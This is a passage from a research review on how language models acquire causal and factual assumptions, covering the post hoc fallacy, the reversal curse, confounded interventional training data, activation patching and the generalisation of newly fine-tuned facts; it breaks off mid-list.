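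Testing the model on pairs of events that happened in a known order but had no causal connection would help separate these possibilities. The training scenarios included such pairs, but the paper reports no score on them for the model trained on time facts. If that model also inferred a cause for about 71% of them, it would be following the post hoc rule without distinguishing real causes from coincidences. If the figure were 20%, it would have learned to use some real evidence of causation, perhaps that causally linked events often appear in the same scenario. Repeating the comparison after the repair would show whether the model had become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart or only less likely to infer a cause for any pair.

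It would also show more clearly how harmful the fallacy is. 100 events form 4,950 possible pairs, so if 108 of those pairs are direct causal links, a random pair has only about a 2% chance of being one. A model that usually assumed a cause would be wrong about most of the pairs it had never been told about.

The closest result to this test comes from a model trained on all three kinds of fact. It correctly answered that there was no causal relation for only 47.5% of unrelated pairs, so it gave a causal answer for the other 52.5%, compared with 15.5% for the model trained on place alone. Facts about time may well account for the increase, but the counterfactuals could also have contributed.

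### Do models confuse "then" with "so"?

Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, tested whether models distinguish cause from order in time. They collected 600 pairs of English sentences about everyday events. In some pairs the events were causally related, in some one event only followed the other in time, and in some the sentences shared only a topic. They joined the sentences of each pair with "so", "because", "then" and "after", in both orders, which made 4,800 items. Fifteen native speakers rated how acceptable each item was, and the connective with the highest average rating became the correct answer.

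For five open models, the researchers calculated which connective made the whole item most probable. They could not do this for GPT-4o, so they asked it to rate the items, as people had.

| Connective people preferred | Meaning | Accuracy of open models | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | The first event causes the second | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| "because" | The second event causes the first | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
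| "then" | The first event comes before the second | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| "after" | The first event comes after the second | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Choosing among the four connectives at random would give 0.25, so the open models did worse than chance on "after". Miliani and colleagues conclude that models tend to mistake relations in time for causal ones and that the order of the events strongly affects their answers. GPT-4o's most common error, confusing time with cause while getting the order right, also fits this conclusion.

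The confusion is somewhat smaller than the numbers suggest. An item counts as temporal even if people rated "then" only slightly above "so", and a model that chooses "so" for such an item is barely wrong. Choosing the most probable wording also favours connectives that are common in general. When the researchers instead asked the open model Falcon for ratings, it scored 0.88 on "after" and 0.05 or less on the other three, the opposite of its results from probabilities. This reversal suggests that the results don't reflect a stable assumption about causes.

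In a third version of the test, models filled in the missing connective, and GPT-4o's accuracy on "so" was as low as 0.16. The prompt printed in the paper offers "thus" instead of "so", which could explain much of that drop.

ExpliCa includes the purely temporal pairs that the post hoc test lacked. But all seven models it tested were instruction-tuned, so its results can't show whether the confusion began in pretraining.

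### Stories told backwards

A story can describe events out of order. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used this to test whether models take the event mentioned first as the cause. They generated about 2,500 short texts from known causal graphs, mostly simple chains. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser, but the text described the fundraiser first and then traced each event back to its cause. The texts stated the causal links explicitly, so careful reading was enough to find the answer. Researchers who had not seen the graphs reconstructed the correct chain from 98 of 100 sampled texts.

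GPT-4o answered questions about these chains well when the text followed the causal order but much worse when the text reversed it, especially for long chains. It often took the event mentioned earlier to be the cause. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples did not help much. These errors are better evidence of a real position heuristic than the experiment with invented events, because the model picked the wrong cause even though the text stated the right one.

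Yamin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to extract the causal graph from each story, and read the answers from that graph. Accuracy became as high for backward stories as for forward ones. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model both its own graph and the story. So GPT-4o could work out the causal order but did not reliably use it when answering with the story in its prompt.

That study also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and all of its models are now old. The evidence from newer models concerns time rather than cause. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four recent models on which of two events in a narrative came first. GPT-6-Luna was right for 43.6% of pairs told in chronological order and 28.2% of pairs told in reverse, and the other three models showed similar gaps. However, reversed pairs also differed in other ways, such as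 how far apart the two events were in the text. The study found no significant effect of reversal for any model after adjusting for this distance and for the true relation between the events. But Gemini's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt listed the two events out of chronological order, regardless of their order in the narrative.

Models that process images can also be more accurate when word order matches the order of events. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found that such models judged statements about a series of pictures more accurately when the statements used "before" than when they used "after".

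Nobody appears to have repeated Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on a newer model, so it is unclear whether the post hoc tendency has continued to grow with scale.

### The reversal curse

The model trained on "X preceded Y" expected Y's number after X's, but not X's after Y's. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) had already described this problem for ordinary facts in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that learns from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" will not automatically be able to say who the first woman in space was.

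*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment that used invented celebrities to make sure that models had not seen the facts before. For some celebrities, the training text always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for the others it always put the description first. When a prompt reversed the order used in training, the correct completion was no more likely than a random one.

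Left-to-right training on a sentence that gives a name and then a description raises P(description | name), but recovering the name from the description depends on P(name | description). Bayes' rule links the two, so a learner with one consistent set of probabilities would learn both directions from the same sentence. Next-word training does not force a network's predictions to follow this rule across different prompts.

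The reversal curse applies to facts stored in the weights. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. They also note that the question has to be a valid reversal. "Smoking causes cancer" implies "cancer is caused by smoking" but not "cancer causes smoking".

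#### Word order or meaning?

A model could fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it never practised predicting A from B, or because it does not know how "father" relates to "son". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found a way to separate these explanations. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families and then asked two kinds of question about facts like this one:

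- "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the answer, B, still comes after A, as in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" repeats the relation from the training sentence, but the model has to produce A after B.

With suitable training data, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions about inverse relations when the order matched the original sentence. They did far worse when the order was reversed, even if the question used the same relation as the original sentence. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

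This is strong evidence that word order was the main obstacle in these models. But the models were small, their text came from a few templates, and Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of forward and reverse questions in a pretrained model.

Changing the direction of training also helps in larger models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling in blanks, correctly answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions, while Llama answered none correctly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a model on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving chosen parts such as names intact in the backwards version. This greatly improved its answers to reversed questions.

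A model may get both directions right without treating them as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words, which raised accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities from near zero to 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B. If training never required a model to predict the name, accuracy stayed at 0%. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked about as different as two separate facts, and a linear probe found no consistent signature of reversal. The models seemed to have stored the two directions separately, though a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

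Jeon and colleagues found a closer connection in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. In a simplified one-layer version, the evidence that the word B gives for a hidden word A is the product of two terms:

α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the learned association from B to A, and α is the attention the model gives to B, which depends on B's position in the sentence. Training on "A is B" with A hidden increases Y(A, B), and the model can use the same association when B comes first. This conclusion assumes that position affects only attention, which is true of many current models but not of BERT, one of the models Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, so it need not conflict with the evidence for separate storage.

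#### Reversing facts without reversed examples

Word order may not be the whole explanation, because a left-to-right model can learn to reverse some facts without seeing them reversed. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about who is married to whom. With these sentences, a pretrained model with 1 billion weights that had learned only facts like "Alice's husband is Bob" answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

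Ma and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can show this effect under simplifying assumptions, including that it represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. When the model trains only on the original facts, it gives every candidate wife the same score. The extra sentences make it connect each name to itself, and the simplest set of weights that does this while still fitting the original facts also gives the right wife the highest score. They suggest that the model learns in pretraining that the two relations are opposites.

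This result fits an explanation proposed in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025), that a transformer represents the same person inconsistently in different roles. If "Alice" as the subject of a sentence and "Alice" as an answer are poorly connected inside the network, a sentence that uses the name in both roles could connect them. The model still failed half the reversed questions, but the method's success shows that left-to-right prediction doesn't make them impossible to answer. It doesn't prove Wang and Sun's explanation.

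For causal knowledge, the reversal curse is likely to matter most in diagnosis, where the task is to infer a cause from its effect. A model that has only read sentences of the form "a blocked filter causes overheating" may be able to list the effects of a blocked filter but fail to name the filter as a possible cause when an engine overheats. Adding sentences such as "overheating can be caused by a blocked filter" to the training data is safer than training on reversed text. Reversing the order of the phrases in the original sentence produces "overheating causes a blocked filter", which is a different causal claim and probably a false one.

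## Can pretraining data be designed to give a model better causal assumptions?

In small artificial settings, researchers have designed training data that teach a transformer useful causal rules. More data from interventions is not enough by itself. In the most direct test, models trained entirely on interventions still copied the direction of a misleading correlation when their prompts contained it. Designed data can also create new biases. Some of the same models learned to predict that causes increase their effects, because that was true in every world they had trained on. Nobody has yet shown that such data would improve the causal assumptions of a full-size language model.

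### When correlation points the wrong way

Interventions are most useful when correlation is misleading. An extreme case is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In this invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
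| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. Overall, patients who took it recovered less often, because most of them were severely ill. If severity is the only confounder, the effect of giving everyone the drug follows from the two groups, each of which contains half of the patients:

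P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

A learner who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the drug does harm.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds with the same conflict, each a causal system of 5 to 12 numerical variables. In the test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden confounder pushed X and Y in opposite directions, so high values of X usually went with low values of Y.

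Xun trained transformers with 25.7 million weights from scratch on text generated from such worlds. The model read a few records from one world and then predicted Y after someone set X to a given value. The records came in four kinds:

- observations of all the variables
- interventions on randomly chosen variables
- interventions on X itself, which Xun calls probes
- a mixture of observations and probes

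Xun also trained a version without any records. It rarely gave a wrong direction, but only because its predictions for Y hardly changed with X.

To score a model, Xun collected its predictions for five values of X and fitted a line through them. The true effect was positive in every test world, so a slope above 0.05 counted as correct, one below −0.05 as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

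### More interventions did not fix the direction

Xun first used prompts that contained only observations, and varied the share of training samples drawn from interventions, from 0% to 100%. Accuracy did not rise with that share, as it should have if interventional data taught causal direction. It was 50% without any interventions, when the model was just guessing, and between 20% and 40% at the five higher levels, with no upward trend. The slopes grew steeper, from 0.169 to 0.384 in size, but stayed in the wrong direction. The models had apparently learned from interventions how strongly Y responds, but still copied the direction from the observations.

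This failure is not very surprising. When a confounder is hidden, observations alone can't reveal the direction of an effect, just as the bottom row of the table can't reveal that the drug works. Copying the correlation also gave the right answer to most training questions, since only a small share of them concerned a confounded pair.

Prompts that contain probes are a fairer test because probes reveal the direction. Xun trained a separate model for each kind of prompt, drew all the training samples from interventions, and tested each model on its own kind of prompt in the same 50 worlds.

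| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and probes | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Probes | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model with only probes did about as well as the evidence allowed. Each prompt contained four noisy records, so even a perfect reader would sometimes get the direction wrong. Xun estimated this error rate at 26% for a single set of records and 9% after averaging over eight sets, as in the table. The model reversed the direction in 4 of 50 worlds, or 8%.

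With mixed prompts, the model still reversed the effect in 19 worlds, even though it had the probes it needed. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave almost identical counts.

### Removing the misleading records

These counts don't show whether the model with mixed prompts never learned to use probes or learned to but didn't. To find out, Xun changed only the finished model's prompts. Without the observations, the model gave the correct direction in 7 of 9 worlds. A larger test kept four probes in every prompt and replaced the four observations beside them. The table covers the 33 worlds in which the model gave readable answers every time.

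| Observations in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from the same world | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| From the same world, scrambled to remove correlations | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Real, from a different world | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| All zeros | 25 | 7 | 1 |

So the model could use probes, but the observations interfered. Any realistic numbers caused some interference, even ones without a relevant correlation. The world's own correlation seemed to add to it, although with 33 worlds that extra effect could be chance. The model also did worse with more observations. In 37 worlds, it was correct 31 times with one observation in the prompt, 22 times with two and 17 times with four.

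Xun also reports that doubling the number of probes in the mixed prompts from two to four did not help. That result needs checking, because the two published scores are identical to three decimal places, and the extra probes should have changed at least a few predictions.

#### Activation patching

Xun used activation patching to locate the interference inside the network. This method runs a network on two different prompts and copies activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) from one run into the other at a chosen place. If the output then matches the output of the run they came from, the copied activations were enough to produce the difference between the two runs.

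Here, one prompt contained the real observations and the other had zeros in their place. Xun copied activations from the run with zeros into the run with real observations, and measured how much of the difference in slope this restored:

release = (patched slope − slope with real observations) / (slope with zeros − slope with real observations)

Suppose the slope is −0.20 with real observations and 0.30 with zeros. If patching raises the first slope to 0.28, the release is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, which is almost complete.

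In the first seven of the network's eight layers, patching the positions of the observations gave a release between 0.81 and 1.04, depending on the layer and the training run. Patching all the other positions never gave more than 0.36.

Part of this pattern follows from the method. Replacing everything at those positions in the first layer is nearly the same as replacing the observations in the prompt. In the last layer the release was exactly 0, as expected, since no later layer remains to carry the change to the answer. The middle layers are more informative because the network could have copied the misleading information elsewhere by then, yet the positions of the observations still controlled the answer. Xun could not trace the effect to a few components. Patching the eight components that had looked most promising gave a release of only 0.20, which was not reliably better than patching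 random ones.

### A default that nobody intended

In every world Xun used for training, X had a positive effect on Y. To check whether this had biased the models toward positive effects, Xun tested them on causal systems from CLadder, a benchmark built on textbook causal problems. Of 50 systems with a confounder, 23 had a positive effect and 27 a negative one. The model trained on probes gave the wrong direction for 24 of the 27 negative effects, and the model trained on mixed prompts did so for 25. Perfect inference from the same noisy records would have made this mistake 19% to 45% of the time, so noise can't explain most of the errors.

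Xun described the bias with a straight line:

predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A model with no bias towards either direction would have a b of 0. For the model trained on probes, a was 0.21 and b was 0.233. If the true effect were a decrease of 0.4, the line would give 0.21 × (−0.4) + 0.233 ≈ 0.15, which is an increase. The model trained on observations alone had a b close to 0, so the bias towards an increase apparently came from learning to use probes.

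The strength of the default depended partly on chance. When Xun retrained the mixed model with another seed, it got 13 of the 27 negative effects wrong instead of 25.

These models were only pretrained, so this is unusually direct evidence that pretraining data can create a default assumption about causes. Reporting bias in ordinary text could have a similar effect, which would fit the high ratings that chat models gave to useless drugs. The comparison is loose, because ordinary text also describes many causes that reduce or prevent an outcome.

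An obvious remedy is to train on effects in both directions. Xun retrained the models on worlds where the direction was random, and reversed the confounding along with it, so that the correlation still ran opposite to the effect. In worlds like those in training, the new model with probes recovered 74% of the true slope on average, compared with 18% for the old one. On CLadder, b stayed at about 0.21. Xun could not explain why the model still leaned towards a positive answer in unfamiliar systems when its training no longer favoured one.

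The model with mixed prompts gained nothing from retraining, and its average slope in familiar worlds was close to zero. It could have gotten the direction right for every confounded pair by reversing the observed correlation, but such pairs were probably too rare in training for it to learn this simple rule.

### Would a larger model do better?

The interference persisted when Xun repeated the main comparison with larger models, of 0.93 billion weights. The model with mixed prompts reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer (32%), and the model with probes did so in 3 of 50 (6%).

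But the larger models were worse at the task overall. With probes alone, the larger model was correct in 14 worlds, compared with 41 for the small one, and most of its slopes were flat. Both sizes trained for 20,000 steps, which may have been too few for the larger one. All the worlds came from one family of artificial systems, and the records were lists of numbers, so it is unclear whether correlations described in sentences would interfere in the same way.

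### Interventions without a competing correlation

Interventional data worked much better when nothing in the prompt contradicted it. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) generated every causal system that fits a simple four-variable template. Ten numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, set the variables' baselines and their effects on one another, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems.

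Their transformer trained on two kinds of text, each marked with a code for the system it described. One listed the values of the variables, usually after one or two interventions. The other gave answers to counterfactual questions about what would have happened under an intervention, given what was observed. For 1,000 of the systems, the researchers left all the counterfactual answers out of the training data. The model still predicted those answers with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the other systems. Guessing the overall average every time would have given an error of 2.24.

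The model must have combined a general method, learned from counterfactuals about other systems, with what it had learned about each system from the data. The researchers could also read many of a system's ten numbers from the model's activations with linear probes. When they changed one of these numbers inside the network, the predictions shifted to match the altered system.

Their model had an easier task than Xun's. It saw about 3,000 data strings for each system during training, so it could store the system in its weights, while Xun's model had to work out an unfamiliar world from a few noisy records. The systems also had no hidden confounders. The experiment shows that next-token prediction can teach a model to use interventions, but it didn't test what the model does when a correlation conflicts with the result of an intervention.

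### Training on causal rules

A designer can also teach a model causal rules directly, by training it on examples of those rules. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, did this for transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They trained a transformer with 67 million weights from scratch on about 175,000 examples such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." They trained it to predict only the final yes or no.

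The training examples described chains of three to six variables. In the simplest version of the data, every arrow pointed forwards, so each variable caused all the variables mentioned after it. Another version reversed some arrows at random. The researchers trained a model on each version and tested both on graphs with shuffled sentences, reversed arrows and up to nine variables.

| Model | Accuracy, 3 variables | Accuracy, 9 variables |
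|---|---|---|
| Trained on forward chains only | 78% | 61% |
| Trained with some arrows reversed | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 99% | 90% |

A model trained only on forward chains could answer every training question correctly by saying yes whenever the first variable in the question came before the second in the text. Joshi and colleagues produced a similar position heuristic in Llama 2 with uniform sentences, and in both cases more varied training data helped. The model trained on varied chains also did better than chance on branching graphs, which it had never seen, although its accuracy fell to 68% with 12 variables.

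Vashishtha and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of data and tested it on Corr2Cause, a benchmark for judging which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. The model's F1 score, which balances missed answers against false alarms, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29, but its overall accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. They also taught the model d-separation, a rule for determining from a causal graph which variables are independent. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on yes-or-no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple-choice questions. The 60% comes from the paper's results table, but the text gives 30%. All these percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 questions of each type, which would make the gains three and five questions.

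*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports similar transfer. Its training questions came from causal simulators written as code with nonsense variable names. The improvement carried over to medical variables and to descriptions in ordinary language. Both this result and the Llama experiment come from further training existing language models, so neither shows what the same data would do in pretraining.

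Rules like transitivity help a model draw conclusions from causal links stated in the text. They would not have helped Xun's models, which had to infer from conflicting records which way an effect went. Transitivity can also fail. For example, a drug might raise blood pressure through one route and lower it equally through another, so each step is a real cause but the drug has no overall effect. Vashishtha and colleagues assume that such exact cancellation does not occur.

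### Listing causes before effects

Training text could also put causes before their effects every time, in the hope that the model would learn to predict each event from its causes. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, found that this ordering is not enough. The experiment used artificial systems of 64 variables and transformers with up to 85 million weights. A program calculated each variable from its causes, then flipped its sign with a probability of 25%. Variables further down the causal graph depended on the resulting value. In the test, the model had to predict the value before any flip, which depends only on the causes.

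A model trained on text with causes first never had to ignore effects in training, and its errors rose sharply when the test text mentioned a variable's effects before asking about the variable. A model trained on shuffled text learned to use effects as clues. This lowered its training error, because an effect reveals whether the flip happened, but raised its test error. Using effects as clues helps in diagnosis, where the task is to find out what actually happened, but leads to errors when the question is what the causes alone would produce.

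Arpit's solution shows the model each example in two orders, one with the variable's effects after it and one with all of them before it. The model learns to predict the text and also to give the same answer in the second order as in the first. Models trained this way had the lowest errors regardless of how many effects came first. But the method requires a designer to know what causes what, which is easy in an artificial world and much harder for ordinary web pages.

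### What models learn without special design

Some causal reasoning can emerge from ordinary next-token prediction. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each. Every training example contained three symbols in random order, one for a common cause and two for its effects. The factory example has the same structure, since falling pressure both opens the valve and stops the pump.

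The cause had one of two values, and each effect matched it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8 and both values of the cause are initially equally likely, one effect gives odds of 4:1 for the matching value. Two effects that agree give odds of 16:1 (4 × 4), or a probability of about 0.94. The researchers used three sets of symbols with different probabilities. For one set, they never trained the model to infer the cause from both effects together. Its predictions in those cases were still much closer to the Bayesian answer than those of a random baseline, although its average error was about ten times larger than elsewhere. Evidently, the model had learned how to combine evidence from training on the other two sets and applied the same method to this one.

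Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, asked whether language models have the inductive biases needed to discover which tokens in a sequence influence later ones. They trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that the models learned which tokens are independent of each other when the rest are known. Causal discovery algorithms require this information. The models did this by ranking probabilities correctly, without matching their exact values. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, likewise use a pretrained next-token model to recover causal graphs from sequences of events.

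Influence between tokens differs from causation in the world a text describes, a distinction Mohammadpour and Franke also draw. In a news report, the word "flood" may come first and make "rain" more likely to follow, although the rain caused the flood. Success at finding links between tokens therefore doesn't imply that a model trained on ordinary text has good assumptions about causes.

### Artificial data before real text

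Artificial systems could also supply a general starting point for learning from text, and training on them can transfer broadly. The transformer that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained only on random causal systems could predict Wikipedia text, learn from examples in its prompt to judge which of two numbers was larger, and compress source code, speech and music better than standard compression programs. But its training data contained only the output of the causal systems and no interventions, so nothing in its training rewarded it for telling a cause from a correlation. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did not test it on causal questions. By contrast, *TabCausal* (2026) describes a model for tables of numbers whose artificial training data include interventions and supply the true causal graph as the answer.

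Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest combining their artificial data with real text, but experiments on simpler artificial data suggest this may not help reliably. In "pre-pretraining", a language model trains briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matched brackets, before training on real text. An earlier study reported, from a single training run, that this reduced the amount of text a model needed by 33%. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tried the method with six natural languages and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

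Their smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and method of splitting text into tokens. Pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 of these combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for the other 22. English benefited most consistently, with gains in all three runs for 7 of its 8 combinations. These experiments measured how quickly models learned to predict text, not how they reasoned about causes. But Xun's positive default also varied with the random seed, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that an artificial causal dataset improves a model's assumptions.

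## When does a newly taught claim carry over to new cases?

A newly taught claim carries over best when it builds on knowledge that a simple formula can extract from the model's activations. This predicts carry-over better than whether the model can recall that knowledge on request. If the claim contradicts what the model has already learned, training on many documents that treat it as true can still make the model use it in reasoning, though the model tends to abandon the least plausible claims under scrutiny. Nearly all the evidence concerns general facts, such as which continent a city is on, and nobody appears to have run the same tests on a set of causal claims.

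### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people until it could complete the biographies' facts with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers covering half of these people. Its accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, even when it had seen each person's biography 1,350 times. Its accuracy was much higher when the pretraining text described each person in several different ways.

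*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a related condition for very simple networks. Fine-tuning can skip some of the stored facts, but it has to cover enough of the sentence patterns that expressed such facts in the pretraining data. Otherwise the network may remain unable to retrieve the facts that fine-tuning skipped.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary language models. They call a fact active if the model can build on it when learning something new, and inert if the model can only recall it. They turned relations that models already know into new ones to find out what makes a fact active.

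In one example, which used the relation between a place and its continent, the researchers gave each continent a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences about a novel that gave the animals for some of the places. One sentence, for example, said that the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences never mentioned continents or the rule behind the animals. The model then had to choose the animal for places left out of the fine-tuning, such as Munich, in a sentence with new wording. It could do this reliably only by using what it had already learned about where those places are.

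### Reading a relation with a linear probe

Mehri and Schütze expected the new relation to generalise well if the old one was linearly readable, and they measured this with a linear probe before any fine-tuning. When a model reads "Paris is located in", each layer represents "Paris" as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compressed this list to 16 numbers, using the directions in which the places differ most:

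z_k = v_k · (h − μ) / σ_k

Here μ is the average list over all the places, v_k is the k-th direction, and σ_k is the spread of the places along it. The probe gives each continent a score, a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant, and picks the continent with the highest score. If there were only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.4, the weights were 2 and 1 for Europe and −1 and 3 for Asia, and the constants were zero, Europe would score 2.0 and Asia −2.4. Because the probe only computes weighted sums, it succeeds only if the activations already separate the continents in a simple way. The researchers always tested it on places it had not been trained on, and subtracted from its accuracy that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

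They did this for 70 relations and 11 open models, both base and post-trained, with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so failures to memorise do not explain differences in the test results. The table shows how two properties of a relation correlated with generalisation to new subjects, after controlling for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large collection of pretraining text.

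| Property of the original relation | Correlation with generalisation, range over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for all four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The choice of animals hardly mattered. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one base model with 13 other kinds of label, such as artifacts and events, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 in the post-trained version, so the link does not depend on post-training.

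The models' mistakes also tended to follow the structure that the probe had found. If "zebra" is the label for Asia and a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 such errors in this way and checked which measurements of the original model would have predicted them, splitting the credit when several did. The probe's top three answers received credit for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The three answers that the original model itself rated highest received credit for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Almost four fifths of the errors had explanations other than the probe, or none.

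This is a correlation, and the study did not change a relation's linear readability to see whether generalisation changed with it. The probe and the fine-tuned model both learned to sort subjects into groups from the same set of examples, so anything that makes a grouping hard to learn would hurt both. The controls cover some of these difficulties, such as having few examples, but they can't cover all.

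### Why some knowledge has this structure

Some relations may become linearly readable because pretraining text mentions their pairs often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this with a different measure of linearity. For each relation, they fitted one formula that converts the model's representation of a subject, s, into its representation of the answer, o:

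o ≈ Ws + b

They then used the formula to edit the model. For instance, they changed the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. In the OLMo models, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the pretraining data. The edits worked almost perfectly once a relation's subject-answer pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. For OLMo, this held at every stage of pretraining they tested.

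The relation between stars and their constellations behaved much like inert knowledge. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues did not fine-tune the model on anything that built on this relation, so whether it is inert remains open. Their result also suggests a gap in Mehri and Schütze's controls, which included the frequency of the subjects but not of the pairs.

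Models with the same training data can end up with different representations, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in random seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models could learn the map only from these statements.

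The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In training, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, and the test mixed the two regions. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Choosing the models with the lowest loss did not help, as the best tenth by loss included only 2 of the 15 that generalised best. The best tenth according to a linear probe included 7 of them, which is better than chance but not reliable.

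Yang and Park went beyond correlation by changing the representations. When they supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network, accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates, which marked each city just as clearly but put it in the wrong place, did not improve accuracy. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activations, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. These models reached 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's predictions instead left accuracy at about 7%.

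This is good evidence that representations formed in pretraining affect what fine-tuning can achieve, at least in a small artificial world. The effect also appeared to some extent in Pythia, a family of real language models. Copying the deeper layers of a better version of Pythia-160M raised a weaker version's accuracy on new two-step questions to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% when the weaker version's own deeper layers were copied. A causal bias measured in one pretrained model might therefore be weaker or absent in another trained on exactly the same text.

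### How a new fact reaches a different question

The new fact also has to end up where the rest of the network can find it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how this happens. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often work out that the people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They propose that three groups of components make this possible:

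- Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as changes in their weights.
- Upstream components pick out "John Doe" in the question and pass it to the place where the link is stored.
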